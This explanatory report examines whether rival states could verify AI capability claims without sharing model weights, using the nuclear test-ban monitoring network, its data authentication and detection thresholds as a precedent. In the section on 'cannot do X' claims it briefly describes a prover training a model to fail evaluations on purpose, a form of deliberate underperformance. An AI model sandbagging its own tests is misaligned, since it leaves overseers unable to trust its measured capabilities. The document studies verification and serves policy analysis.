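# Could Rival States Verify Each Other's AI Capability Claims Without Sharing Model Weights?

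## What is being claimed, and why the weights stay secret

Verifying an AI capability claim means checking what another state says its artificial intelligence can or cannot do. The claim may be a boast ("our model can break into any bank") or a reassurance ("our model cannot help anyone make a pathogen"), and a rival has reason to doubt either. The United States and China make the most powerful models, and in 2026 they opened official talks about AI. Each would like to know what the other has, but neither will hand over its models for inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is a precedent from arms control, because its sensor network records explosions without access to anyone's weapons.

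*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the American and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. It defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. This definition requires confidence rather than proof, and how much confidence a state needs depends on what it would lose if the claim were false. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that the check must not compromise the AI system's security or its owner's proprietary information.

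### The terms

An AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed for a hundred days perform about 8.6 × 10^25.

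An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. A tester might give the model 200 programs, each with a known security flaw, and count how many it breaks into without human help. The score depends partly on elicitation, which is the tester's effort to get the model's best performance through better prompts and tools, extra training, and more tries.

The prover is the party that makes a claim and owns the hardware and models, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. If China claims that one of its models fails the break-in test, China is the prover and the United States is the verifier. The roles swap when the United States makes the claim.

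A hash commitment lets the prover commit to a specific file without showing it. The prover runs the weights through a public function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, and gives the verifier that string. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. If the prover commits to a model in March and brings a model to a test in June, the verifier can check whether it is the same file, as long as equipment that both sides trust computes the second hash. The string doesn't show how good the model is or reveal anything about other files that the prover never hashed.

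### Why nobody lends out a model

Unlike inspecting a missile, receiving a model's weights gives the inspector a working copy. The recipient can run it on their own chips with all the original's capabilities, train it further, remove its refusals, or study it for weaknesses that the original shares. Lending the weights for a week amounts to giving them away, because nobody can take the copy back. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists proof of secure erasure among the supporting tools for verification, but such a proof covers only the memory of a machine under observation, not a copy already moved to another machine.

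The current rivalry makes even partial disclosure hard to imagine. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. China called the accusation groundless. Whoever is right, the US government considers even a model's answers worth protecting, and anyone who has the weights can generate as many answers as they like.

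Washington also restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) describes new steps the Commerce Department took on 16 November to limit that access, including to chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a copy of the weights would defeat much of the purpose of those controls.

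Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can test those models themselves. Capability claims are harder to verify when companies and states keep the weights private. The secrecy can extend well beyond the weights, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as a data centre's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information.

### Four kinds of claim

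A state that claims its model can do X has a motive to exaggerate, perhaps to deter a rival or to get better terms in a negotiation. This is the easiest kind of claim to check, because a few successes on tasks the verifier chose provide most of the evidence needed. The verifier must also rule out cheating, such as a human expert secretly typing the answers or a model that saw the questions beforehand. An honest state may still decline to give the demonstration, because the rival would learn that X is possible and roughly how well the model does it.

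A prover may instead claim that its model cannot do X. Its motive would be to understate the model's capability, for instance because a treaty forbids X or because admitting to it would alarm the other side. This claim is much harder to verify than the claim that a model can do X, which requires only one way of prompting and equipping the model that works. The verifier would have to establish that no such way exists, and even a thousand failed attempts don't rule out success on the next. The prover can also cause failures by training the model to do badly on this kind of task or by supplying poor tools. Even an honest prover may be wrong, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges many properties of frontier models difficult to verify even for the people who built them.

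A state might claim, "The model you tested is the one we run." A state lying about this would want to submit a weaker model than the one it uses if it had promised that its models were weak, or a stronger one if it had boasted. One of Amodo's examples of what the United States and China might verify is that the model running on certain machines, perhaps for a company's own AI research, is a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. Hash commitments suit this claim because verifying it means checking whether two files are the same, without judging capability.

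A state that says "We have no stronger model" may be tempted to hide one. The claim covers every model on every machine the state controls, including machines the verifier doesn't know about, so nothing the state chooses to show can prove it. A state that has fallen behind may instead bluff by hinting that it has a stronger model than it has shown. This is a boast without a demonstration, and the rival can ask for one.

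In practice, governments will tend to combine several of these claims in one statement. A state that says "We cannot do X" is asserting that its best declared model cannot do X, that this is the model it actually runs, and that it has no better model elsewhere. A rival could confirm two of these and still be badly wrong about the third.

### When a rival could accept the result

Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties in verifying another country's evaluations: ensuring that the correct model is tested, that the process is secure for both parties, and that the test is effective. Confirming an evaluation requires all three. Confirming a claim about a whole state's capability also requires showing that the state held back no better model.

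The verifier needs evidence that the weights under test match the weights in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside protected hardware and comparing the code and weights there with those the prover uses in deployment or training. Without some such link, the verifier can't tell whether the test results apply to the model in use.

The prover needs to keep its weights secret, and the verifier needs to keep its questions secret. If the questions leak, the prover can train on them, and the next test will measure memory instead of capability. The verifier must also know that nobody altered the score. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement to address these concerns, in which both sides review the code that will run the test, the prover supplies the model, the verifier supplies the questions, and each learns only the final result. Recent chips already allow some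 of this, but the Board thinks the confidentiality is unlikely to hold against everything a state could attempt. Scher and Thiergart share this doubt.

Verifying a capability claim requires an effective test, because a badly elicited model scores low whatever it is capable of. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluations was in its early stages, and that evaluations might still be unable to measure many important properties even after engineers had solved the problems of security and authenticity. Weak tests undermine "cannot do X" claims far more than "can do X" claims, because a weak test can only err towards failure, which is the result a prover claiming "cannot do X" has promised.

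A state could also claim that it has no better model than those it has released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen anonymous sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have made public. Some of the evidence is public. Mathematicians had tried for more than 150 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis before one at Anthropic presented a proof, using a research model that the company has not released. Mills also describes a debate inside both companies about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If they do, a rival that tests only released models will learn less and less about what the companies have.

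A country's best model may be undisclosed without any deception, since every model exists inside a company before the public sees it, and a developer may hold one back for good safety reasons. An evaluation with the right weights, no leaks and strong elicitation can therefore give an accurate result for a model that is only the country's second best.

More rigorous testing can't detect a model that a state withholds, so the verifier has to look at the hardware instead. Scher and Thiergart treat that work under separate goals: locating a state's AI chips and checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. Any assurance also becomes outdated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. At that rate, a frontier model trained a year after the test would use about four times as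 much compute as one trained at the time of the test.

### Where the diplomacy stands

The US and Chinese governments now talk about AI, but neither has publicly proposed checking the other's models. Lim and Kok report that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. The push for verification came from industry. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo takes this to mean verification technology, used alongside intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and audits. It is a hardware firm that builds such tools, so it has an interest in how people understand the request.

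China and the US held their first AI dialogue during the September round of economic and trade consultations, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote on 25 September, in *Before the first AI crisis*, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released its list of outcomes. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, and to meet again by November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China confirmed both outcomes in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). An Associated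 Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole.

The closest anyone has come to putting verification on the agenda was on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A longer version of the story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), specifies that this meant testing before release. It also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent spoke, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary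 did not list pre-release testing among the topics. By then the governments had still not said who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident, and they had announced no separate date for the November round.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, AsiaOne reported, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. By 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Neither side's account of Shenzhen mentions verification or reports that the promised November round of the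 dialogue took place. The leaders are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

A government that reports an accident through the incident channel will be making an unverified claim about what one of its models did, and its rival will have to decide whether to believe it. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and responding to it, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Exchanging testing methods would help with one of the four conditions, since two states can hardly agree that a test was effective until they agree on how to test. It would not settle which model took the test, who could see inside it, or what else the prover had. EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive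 technical information but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

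## How the test-ban network records an explosion

Rival governments already receive daily readings from instruments on each other's territory. The United States, Russia and China all host monitoring stations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is operating. The CTBT Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna builds the network and processes its data for the 187 states that have signed the treaty.

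The sensors make up the International Monitoring System (IMS), which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 307 of those 337 facilities had passed certification by the end of 2025.

| Facility | What it measures | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | Ground motion, reporting continuously | 50 | 45 |
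| Auxiliary seismic station | Ground motion, reporting on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic station | Sound in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide station | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratory | Air samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |

### What the stations measure

The seismic stations matter most, because a state testing in secret would probably do so underground. In *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), the National Academy of Sciences judged that underground was the best environment for evading detection and that seismology was the most effective way to monitor it.

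Thirty of the fifty primary seismic stations are arrays, which spread a group of seismometers over several kilometres. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a technical chapter written mostly by the organisation's staff, explains how combining their recordings makes a wave easier to distinguish from noise. A passing wave reaches each seismometer at a slightly different moment, so software shifts the recordings until the wave lines up, then adds them together. With nine seismometers and independent noise, the wave becomes nine times larger but the noise only three times larger, because random noise partly cancels. The wave therefore stands out three times as clearly. The time differences also show which direction the wave came from.

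Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to monitor the world's oceans because one layer of seawater traps sound and carries it very long distances. Six use underwater microphones suspended in that layer. The other five use seismometers on steep-sided islands, where sound hits the underwater slope and turns into a ground wave. The seismometer stations are less sensitive but much cheaper. Infrasound stations measure small changes in air pressure at 0.02 to 4 cycles a second, which is too low for people to hear.

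Radionuclide stations are the only ones that can show an explosion was nuclear. Each station pumps at least 12,000 cubic metres of air a day through a filter, and a detector measures the gamma rays from whatever the filter caught. Particles from an underground test may never reach the air, so forty of the stations are also due to measure radioactive xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything. Xenon can seep up through cracks in the rock, and rain doesn't wash it out of the air. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 26 of the forty xenon systems.

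### A station on a rival's soil

Each host state owns the stations on its territory. A local institution runs them under contract with the CTBTO, which sets the technical standards. The CTBTO lists 2025 renovation projects at seismic stations in Hailar and Lanzhou in China and Norilsk in Russia, and at infrasound stations in Alaska and California. The people who maintain a station may therefore answer to the government whose tests it would record.

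*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a problem in which a host and a monitor must trust the same data, even though each presumes that the other will deceive it.

The IMS uses digital signatures to detect changes to station data. A tamper-resistant device at the station holds a private key, which is a secret number. The station uses this key to calculate a signature for each batch of readings and sends it to Vienna with the readings. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to those exact readings, but nobody can use the public key to produce a new signature. If someone changes a reading on the way, the check fails. The readings also include the time, so a host country can't pass off last week's quiet recording as today's.

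Each station signs its own readings before they leave the site. This matters because some countries collect data from several stations at a national centre before sending them on. The signatures don't hide the data, so the host can read everything that leaves its territory.

*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recommended public keys for a treaty with many members. If all the members shared one secret key instead, any of them could use it to forge data as well as check it. With public keys, the members have to trust only how the CTBTO issues and manages the keys. Craft proposed security requirements for this work in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*.

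A valid signature proves only that the station signed these readings. Simmons assumed that any cheating would involve the data, but a host might interfere with the sensor, for instance by opening the vault and feeding a false signal into the recorder. Draelos therefore called for tamper protection on the sensors, in addition to signatures, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*. Seismic stations now report whether the vault door or borehole lid is open, and the device that holds the private key reports any attempt to tamper with it.

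A host could also switch a station off. The CTBTO would notice quickly, because stations that report continuously must deliver at least 98 per cent of their data, and 97 per cent within five minutes. But an outage alone is weak evidence that the host caused it. Availability of the CTBTO's communications network fell to 96.6 per cent in 2025, largely because of long power cuts and maintenance at some sites.

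The best safeguard is the number of stations outside the host's control. Seismic waves that travel through the deep Earth lose little strength between about 2,000 and 9,000 kilometres from their source, so instruments abroad can record a test even in a very large country. To hide a sizeable explosion, a state would have to falsify data from stations in many other countries and from thousands of seismometers owned by universities and earthquake services. This protection is weaker for smaller explosions, which may register only at nearby stations. The National Academy of Sciences warned against relying on a single station, especially one in the country where the suspicious event took place.

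### From readings to a bulletin

The data go to the International Data Centre (IDC), the CTBTO's processing office in Vienna. Software there works through the recordings from each primary seismic station in ten-minute blocks. It compares the average strength of the signal over about one second with the average over about a minute:

ratio = short-term average ÷ long-term average

When the ratio passes a set limit, the software records a detection. For a typical single-site station, the limit is between 3.5 and 6, depending on the frequency band and the direction of motion.

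A detection at one station might be anything from a distant earthquake to a nearby quarry blast. The next step is to group the detections that came from the same source, which specialists call an event. The software starts with a guess at the event's position *x* and time *t*₀, predicts when the waves should have reached each station, and compares these predictions with the actual arrivals. It then adjusts the guess to make this sum as small as possible:

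Σ [(*tᵢ* − *t*₀ − *Tᵢ*(*x*)) / *σᵢ*]²

Here *tᵢ* is the arrival time at station *i*, *Tᵢ*(*x*) is the predicted travel time from *x* to that station, and *σᵢ* is the expected error. The full calculation also uses the direction and apparent speed of the waves.

A group of detections must score enough points to be listed, and Coyne and colleagues give the scoring rules. The first wave to reach an array earns 1.0 point for its arrival time, 0.4 for its direction and 0.4 for its speed across the array, or 1.8 in total. The automatic list requires 3.55 points, so two arrays are enough, since they total 3.6. The reviewed bulletin requires 4.6, so a third station is necessary. A single-site station is sufficient, because its 1.4 points bring the total to 5.0.

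The IDC produces automatic lists one, three and six hours after the event. The later lists are better because, once the primary stations have roughly located an event, the IDC requests recordings from auxiliary stations within 30 degrees of it (about 3,300 kilometres). Analysts then correct the software's mistakes and add the events it missed to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The IDC currently aims to publish the bulletin within ten days, and will aim for two days once the treaty is in force.

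Analysts are needed because it is difficult to group detections into events. At the prototype data centre that preceded the IDC, 40 per cent or more of a day's detections matched no event, mostly because the source was too small for three stations to record. In 2025 the member states' technical working group approved a newer program, NET-VISA, which uses machine learning to group the detections. Analysts will start from its list of events and will still review the results.

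### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Normally, every event in the bulletin is an earthquake or a mining blast. The IDC can screen out many of the earthquakes by their depth. Nobody can drill a test shaft tens of kilometres down, so the IDC can exclude an event if it is confident that the source was deeper than ten kilometres. About 70 per cent of earthquakes happen under the ocean, where an explosion in the water would also produce very loud underwater sound. If the hydroacoustic stations recorded no such sound, the event was almost certainly an earthquake.

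For shallow events on land, the IDC's most effective test compares two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures fast waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures slower waves that travel along the surface and take about 20 seconds to rise and fall. An explosion is brief and confined to a small space, whereas an earthquake involves slip along a much larger fault and puts more of its energy into the slow waves. When an explosion and a shallow earthquake have the same mb, the earthquake's surface waves are typically six to eight times larger. Because magnitude is logarithmic, the explosion's Ms is then 0.8 to 0.9 units lower than the earthquake's.

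The comparison usually stops working much below magnitude 4, because the surface waves become too weak to detect at long range. For smaller events, seismologists compare P waves with S waves at stations closer to the source. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock in the direction they travel, and S waves shake it from side to side. An explosion pushes outwards on the surrounding rock, which mainly produces P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger S waves.

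The National Academy of Sciences found that methods of this kind worked down to magnitude 3 in many regions if seismologists had good recordings of earlier earthquakes and explosions there. Without those recordings, identifying an event can be slow. On 31 December 1992 an event of about magnitude 2.5 occurred near Russia's former test site on Novaya Zemlya, and it took several months to identify it as a very small earthquake.

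None of these methods can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a single large charge of ordinary explosive. Mining blasts are rarely mistaken for either, since they normally consist of many small charges set off one after another, and the delays show up in the recordings. Proof that an explosion was nuclear has to come from radioactive material.

Nuclear fission produces several radioactive isotopes of xenon, which decay at different rates. The stations measure four: xenon-135, with a half-life of about nine hours, xenon-133m (about two days), xenon-133 (about five days) and xenon-131m (about twelve days). Nuclear reactors also release xenon, but they run for months, so the longer-lived isotopes build up. An explosion produces all its xenon at once, with a larger share of the short-lived isotopes. The ratios between isotopes can therefore show whether the gas came from a reactor or a bomb,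 and roughly how old it is. They are less helpful once the short-lived isotopes have decayed. The background level of xenon also varies a great deal, and the CTBTO has been running three movable detectors in Japan to study it.

The IDC screens out events that look natural and gives technical advice to any state that asks. Under the treaty, each state, not the IDC, judges whether an event was a nuclear explosion and who was responsible, so two governments can reach different conclusions from the same bulletin. A government can combine the IMS data with its national technical means, which are its own intelligence sources, such as satellites and private sensor networks.

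CTBTO officials do sometimes say publicly what an event was. In the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025), Xyoli Pérez Campos, who heads the CTBTO's monitoring division, describes two small seismic events in northern Iran in October 2024 as natural.

### The North Korean test of 12 February 2013

The IMS detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. The third took place at 02:57:51 UTC on 12 February 2013. DIAS's *Irish Seismometers Record North Korea Nuclear Test* (2013) reports that the seismic waves reached Ireland about eleven minutes after the explosion. According to IRIS's *M5.1 Nuclear Explosion*, the IDC's first automatic detections came from up to 25 seismic stations. Member states had the first data little more than an hour after the explosion, before North Korea announced the test that morning.

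In a statement the same day, CTBTO head Tibor Tóth described an "unusual seismic event" with "explosion-like characteristics" (CTBTO, 2013). He said the location roughly matched the 2006 and 2009 tests, but that more data and analysis were needed to establish what kind of event it was. Member states were already analysing the event themselves. DFAT's *Detection and Analysis of the DPRK Nuclear Test in February 2013* describes how Australian government scientists used both IMS and national stations to identify it as suspicious.

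Analysts in Vienna worked around the clock, and member states received the reviewed bulletin by about 17:00 UTC the next day, 38 hours after the explosion. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) gives a magnitude of 4.9 and says that 94 seismic and two infrasound stations recorded the event. It also shows how much the network had improved since the earlier tests, although the 2013 explosion was also larger and therefore easier to locate.

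| North Korean test | IMS stations that recorded it | Area within which the IDC placed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 22 | 880 km² |
| 2009 | 61 | 265 km² |
| 2013 | 96 | 181 km² |

A month later the radionuclide stations had still found nothing they could attribute to the test, so the network had no physical proof of fission. But the seismic evidence pointed to an explosion at a known nuclear test site, and North Korea had said the test was nuclear. South Korea's defence ministry estimated the explosion's force at six to seven kilotons, equal to at least 6,000 tonnes of TNT, so a chemical explosion was hard to believe.

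On 23 April CTBTO (2013) announced that its station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, had detected xenon-131m and xenon-133 earlier that month. A station at Ussuriysk in Russia had detected lower levels. The ratio between the two isotopes was consistent with fission more than 50 days before the measurement, and the test had taken place 55 days before it. JAEA's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*, an analysis by Japan's atomic energy agency, also used the ratio to estimate when the fission took place. The CTBTO used weather data to trace the air backwards and identified the test site as a possible source.

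Even then the evidence was not conclusive. After 55 days only about a thousandth of the xenon-133 remained, and the two shortest-lived isotopes had effectively vanished, so there were fewer ratios to compare. The CTBTO's radionuclide expert, Mika Nikkinen, said that a reactor could have released the gas under certain conditions, although the organisation knew of no such release. *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT international monitoring system* (Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues, 2014) describes the detections as "likely related" to the test. Detection also depends partly on luck. A station in Canada detected xenon two weeks after the 2006 test, but no station found any after the 2009 test.

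### How rival scientists built it

The network was already running on a trial basis when the treaty opened for signature. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War had spent twenty years designing it.

The first attempt was in 1958, when Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to discuss how to police a test ban. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian member of the later expert group, the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, but nobody built them. Further meetings followed. After one in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a standing group with a clear mandate from governments.

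On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. The United States and Romania attended the first session that August, but the Soviet Union and its other Warsaw Pact allies did not. By the fourth session, a year later, the Soviet Union, East Germany, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had taken part. China joined the work in the 1980s.

In the group's early trials in 1978, analysts in each country read their own seismograms and sent only the arrival times and wave heights by telex. Sending the full recordings would have required far more capacity and would have let other countries check the readings themselves. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging them.

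The group ran three large trials, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995 to 2000. It worked mostly with natural earthquakes, so every country could practise on the same events without exposing anyone's weapons programme.

In the 1991 trial, four data centres produced different lists of events even though the experts had shared their data and agreed on procedures in advance. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reports that 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days. The centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, analysed the data and exchanged results daily to reconcile their lists. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins came from all four centres, and about 60 per cent from at least three. About half of the stations were in or around Europe, so coverage of the rest of the world was uneven.

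The next trial used one data centre instead of four. The centre opened in Arlington, Virginia, in January 1995, staffed by scientists from many countries. By August 1996, a month before the treaty opened for signature, 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations in 49 countries had taken part, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1996). The centre ran until February 2000 and listed 99,212 events. The IDC in Vienna then took over its work and software.

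The group's official task was to find ways to detect and identify seismic events, but for its first fifteen years it worked almost entirely on detection. The 1991 report acknowledged that the group had not yet addressed how to identify the source of an event, a question it described as crucial to states' own monitoring of a test ban.

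## How small a test can be detected, and what happens below that size

The CTBT bans nuclear explosions of every size, but its monitoring network can't reliably detect the smallest ones. CTBTO (2026) puts the limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb. A smaller explosion may leave no trace in the recordings, or a trace too faint to explain. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in 2020, and the public evidence for it is one weak seismic signal.

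### What a detection threshold is

The IMS detection threshold is the smallest magnitude that at least three primary seismic stations would record with 90 per cent probability, as Kværna, Johansen and colleagues explain in *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System*. Three is the usual minimum because fewer stations rarely give a usable location. One or two stations may still record an explosion below the threshold, and an explosion right at the threshold has a one-in-ten chance of being recorded by fewer than three.

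NORSAR's *Detection Capability of IMS Primary and Auxiliary Seismic Stations* (2009), a study by Norway's seismic monitoring institute, explains how to calculate a single station's detection threshold. Suppose an earthquake of magnitude 4.5 reaches the station with waves 20 times as strong as the background noise. Magnitude is logarithmic, so the noise is as strong as the waves from an event of magnitude 4.5 − log₁₀ 20, or 3.2. A detection requires waves about three times as strong as the noise, which adds 0.5. The station's threshold for that area at that moment is therefore 3.7.

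NORSAR did this for an array in northern Norway and many earthquakes in one area of China, about 6,300 kilometres away. The detected earthquakes alone gave an average threshold of 3.55. That figure was too low, because a faint earthquake got into the sample only if the noise was low or its waves took a favourable path. Once NORSAR allowed for the earthquakes that the array had missed, the threshold rose to 3.67.

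### From magnitude to tonnes

To turn a magnitude into a yield, seismologists use a formula fitted to past tests. The National Academy of Sciences gives one based on Soviet explosions at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

Here m_b is the body-wave magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. For 500 tonnes, *Y* is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.30, so the magnitude is 4.45 − 0.23 = 4.22. For 10 tonnes, *Y* is 0.01 and its logarithm is −2, so the magnitude is 4.45 − 1.50 = 2.95. Cutting the yield to a fiftieth makes the waves about nineteen times weaker.

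The formula applies to a device packed tightly into hard rock. In clay or water, an explosion a tenth as large or smaller can produce the same magnitude. In soft rock, the explosion may need to be ten times as large.

The 0.75 reflects the practice of firing bigger devices at greater depth, where a smaller share of the energy turns into seismic waves. For small explosions at a fixed depth, the Academy gives a second formula, m_b = 4.4 + log₁₀ *Y*. The two formulas give similar magnitudes at 500 tonnes (4.22 and 4.10) but diverge at 10 tonnes (2.95 and 2.40). An event of magnitude 2.75 could therefore be an explosion of 5 tonnes by the first formula or 22 tonnes by the second.

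In 2002 the Academy calculated that the finished primary network would detect explosions well below the magnitude 4.2 standard, at 30 to 60 tonnes in hard rock, across most of Europe, Asia and North Africa. The CTBTO's figure of 500 tonnes is for the whole network, and its officials have also described it as the size at which the network can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test. As a rough rule, an event must be about half a magnitude unit larger for distant stations to identify it than to detect it.

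The IDC's own bulletin also suggests a detection limit in the hundreds of tonnes for western China and its surroundings. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) counted more than 5,000 events that the IDC had listed there since 2003. Earthquakes become more numerous in a regular way as magnitude falls, but below about magnitude 4.0 the bulletin lists fewer than this pattern predicts, so it is missing real events. Magnitude 4.0 corresponds to 250 tonnes by the Academy's first formula and 400 tonnes by its second.

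With a lower threshold, monitors would have to explain many more events. About 7,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4 and about 60,000 reach magnitude 3, along with perhaps a few hundred chemical explosions.

### The joint experiment of 1988

The first formula uses a constant of 4.45, and Washington and Moscow argued for years about what that constant should be. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. By the formula, a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of 6.08. The Academy gives a constant of about 4.25 for the northern part of Russia's Novaya Zemlya site, and with that constant the same magnitude would imply 277 kilotons. An analyst who used the wrong constant could therefore mistake a lawful test for a large violation.

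The rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath Semipalatinsk does, so analysts who judged Soviet tests by American experience overestimated their size. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over Soviet cheating were still holding up the treaty in the US Senate during the Reagan administration.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two governments each measured one of the other's explosions at close range. Soviet scientists took measurements at a test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans' preferred method used a cable buried close to the device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield without seismic measurements. Each side could then compare the yield it had measured with the magnitude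 that distant stations recorded.

According to the Academy, cooperation around the 1974 treaty gave the two countries a shared understanding of magnitude and yield at their test sites. The treaty entered into force in 1990, with a new protocol that allowed each side to measure the other's larger tests on site. By then, each country had carried out about 300 more underground tests, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by the German foreign-policy institute SWP.

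The experiment worked because both sides were still allowed to test and could set off a large explosion for the other to measure. The United States and China have never run a similar experiment, so they have no joint measurement of an explosion at Lop Nur, China's test site.

### Why the threshold moves

The threshold is lowest where sensitive stations are close by and the ground is quiet. Rock layers can also lower the threshold by focusing waves from one region onto a station. NORSAR calls such regions bright spots. One array in Norway, for example, was exceptionally good at detecting explosions at Semipalatinsk, thousands of kilometres away. Losing a single station can raise the threshold for a whole region. NORSAR found that a primary station in the Central African Republic was among the network's best, but the station had sent no data since January 2003.

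The threshold also changes from hour to hour, and the IDC's software recalculates it every ten seconds. Kværna and colleagues report that waves from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake near the Arctic island of Jan Mayen on 10 March 2025 raised the threshold at four former test sites for about half an hour. After the magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake that July, the threshold near the epicentre stayed high for several hours.

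A state might try to use such an earthquake to hide a test. It would have to keep a device ready for months, judge within minutes that a suitable earthquake had begun, and detonate the device. It would still risk detection, because stations close to the test site record higher-frequency waves that a distant earthquake doesn't reliably mask.

The same calculations can help a state accused of testing. Analysts can use the noise at each station to work out the largest event that could have gone undetected at a given place and time. For Novaya Zemlya, this limit is below magnitude 2.5 most of the time. On quiet days it is close to 2, so even a 10-tonne test in hard rock would be detected then. Kværna and colleagues want the IDC to add this calculation to its routine processing so it is available when someone alleges a test.

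### Muffling a test in a cavity

A state could also fire the device in a large underground cavity. Normally an explosion melts and crushes the rock packed around it, which produces strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy raises the gas pressure instead. The walls flex and spring back without breaking, so the seismic waves are weak. This effect is called decoupling. A decoupling factor of 10 means that a 100-tonne explosion in a cavity produces seismic waves like those of a 10-tonne explosion in packed rock.

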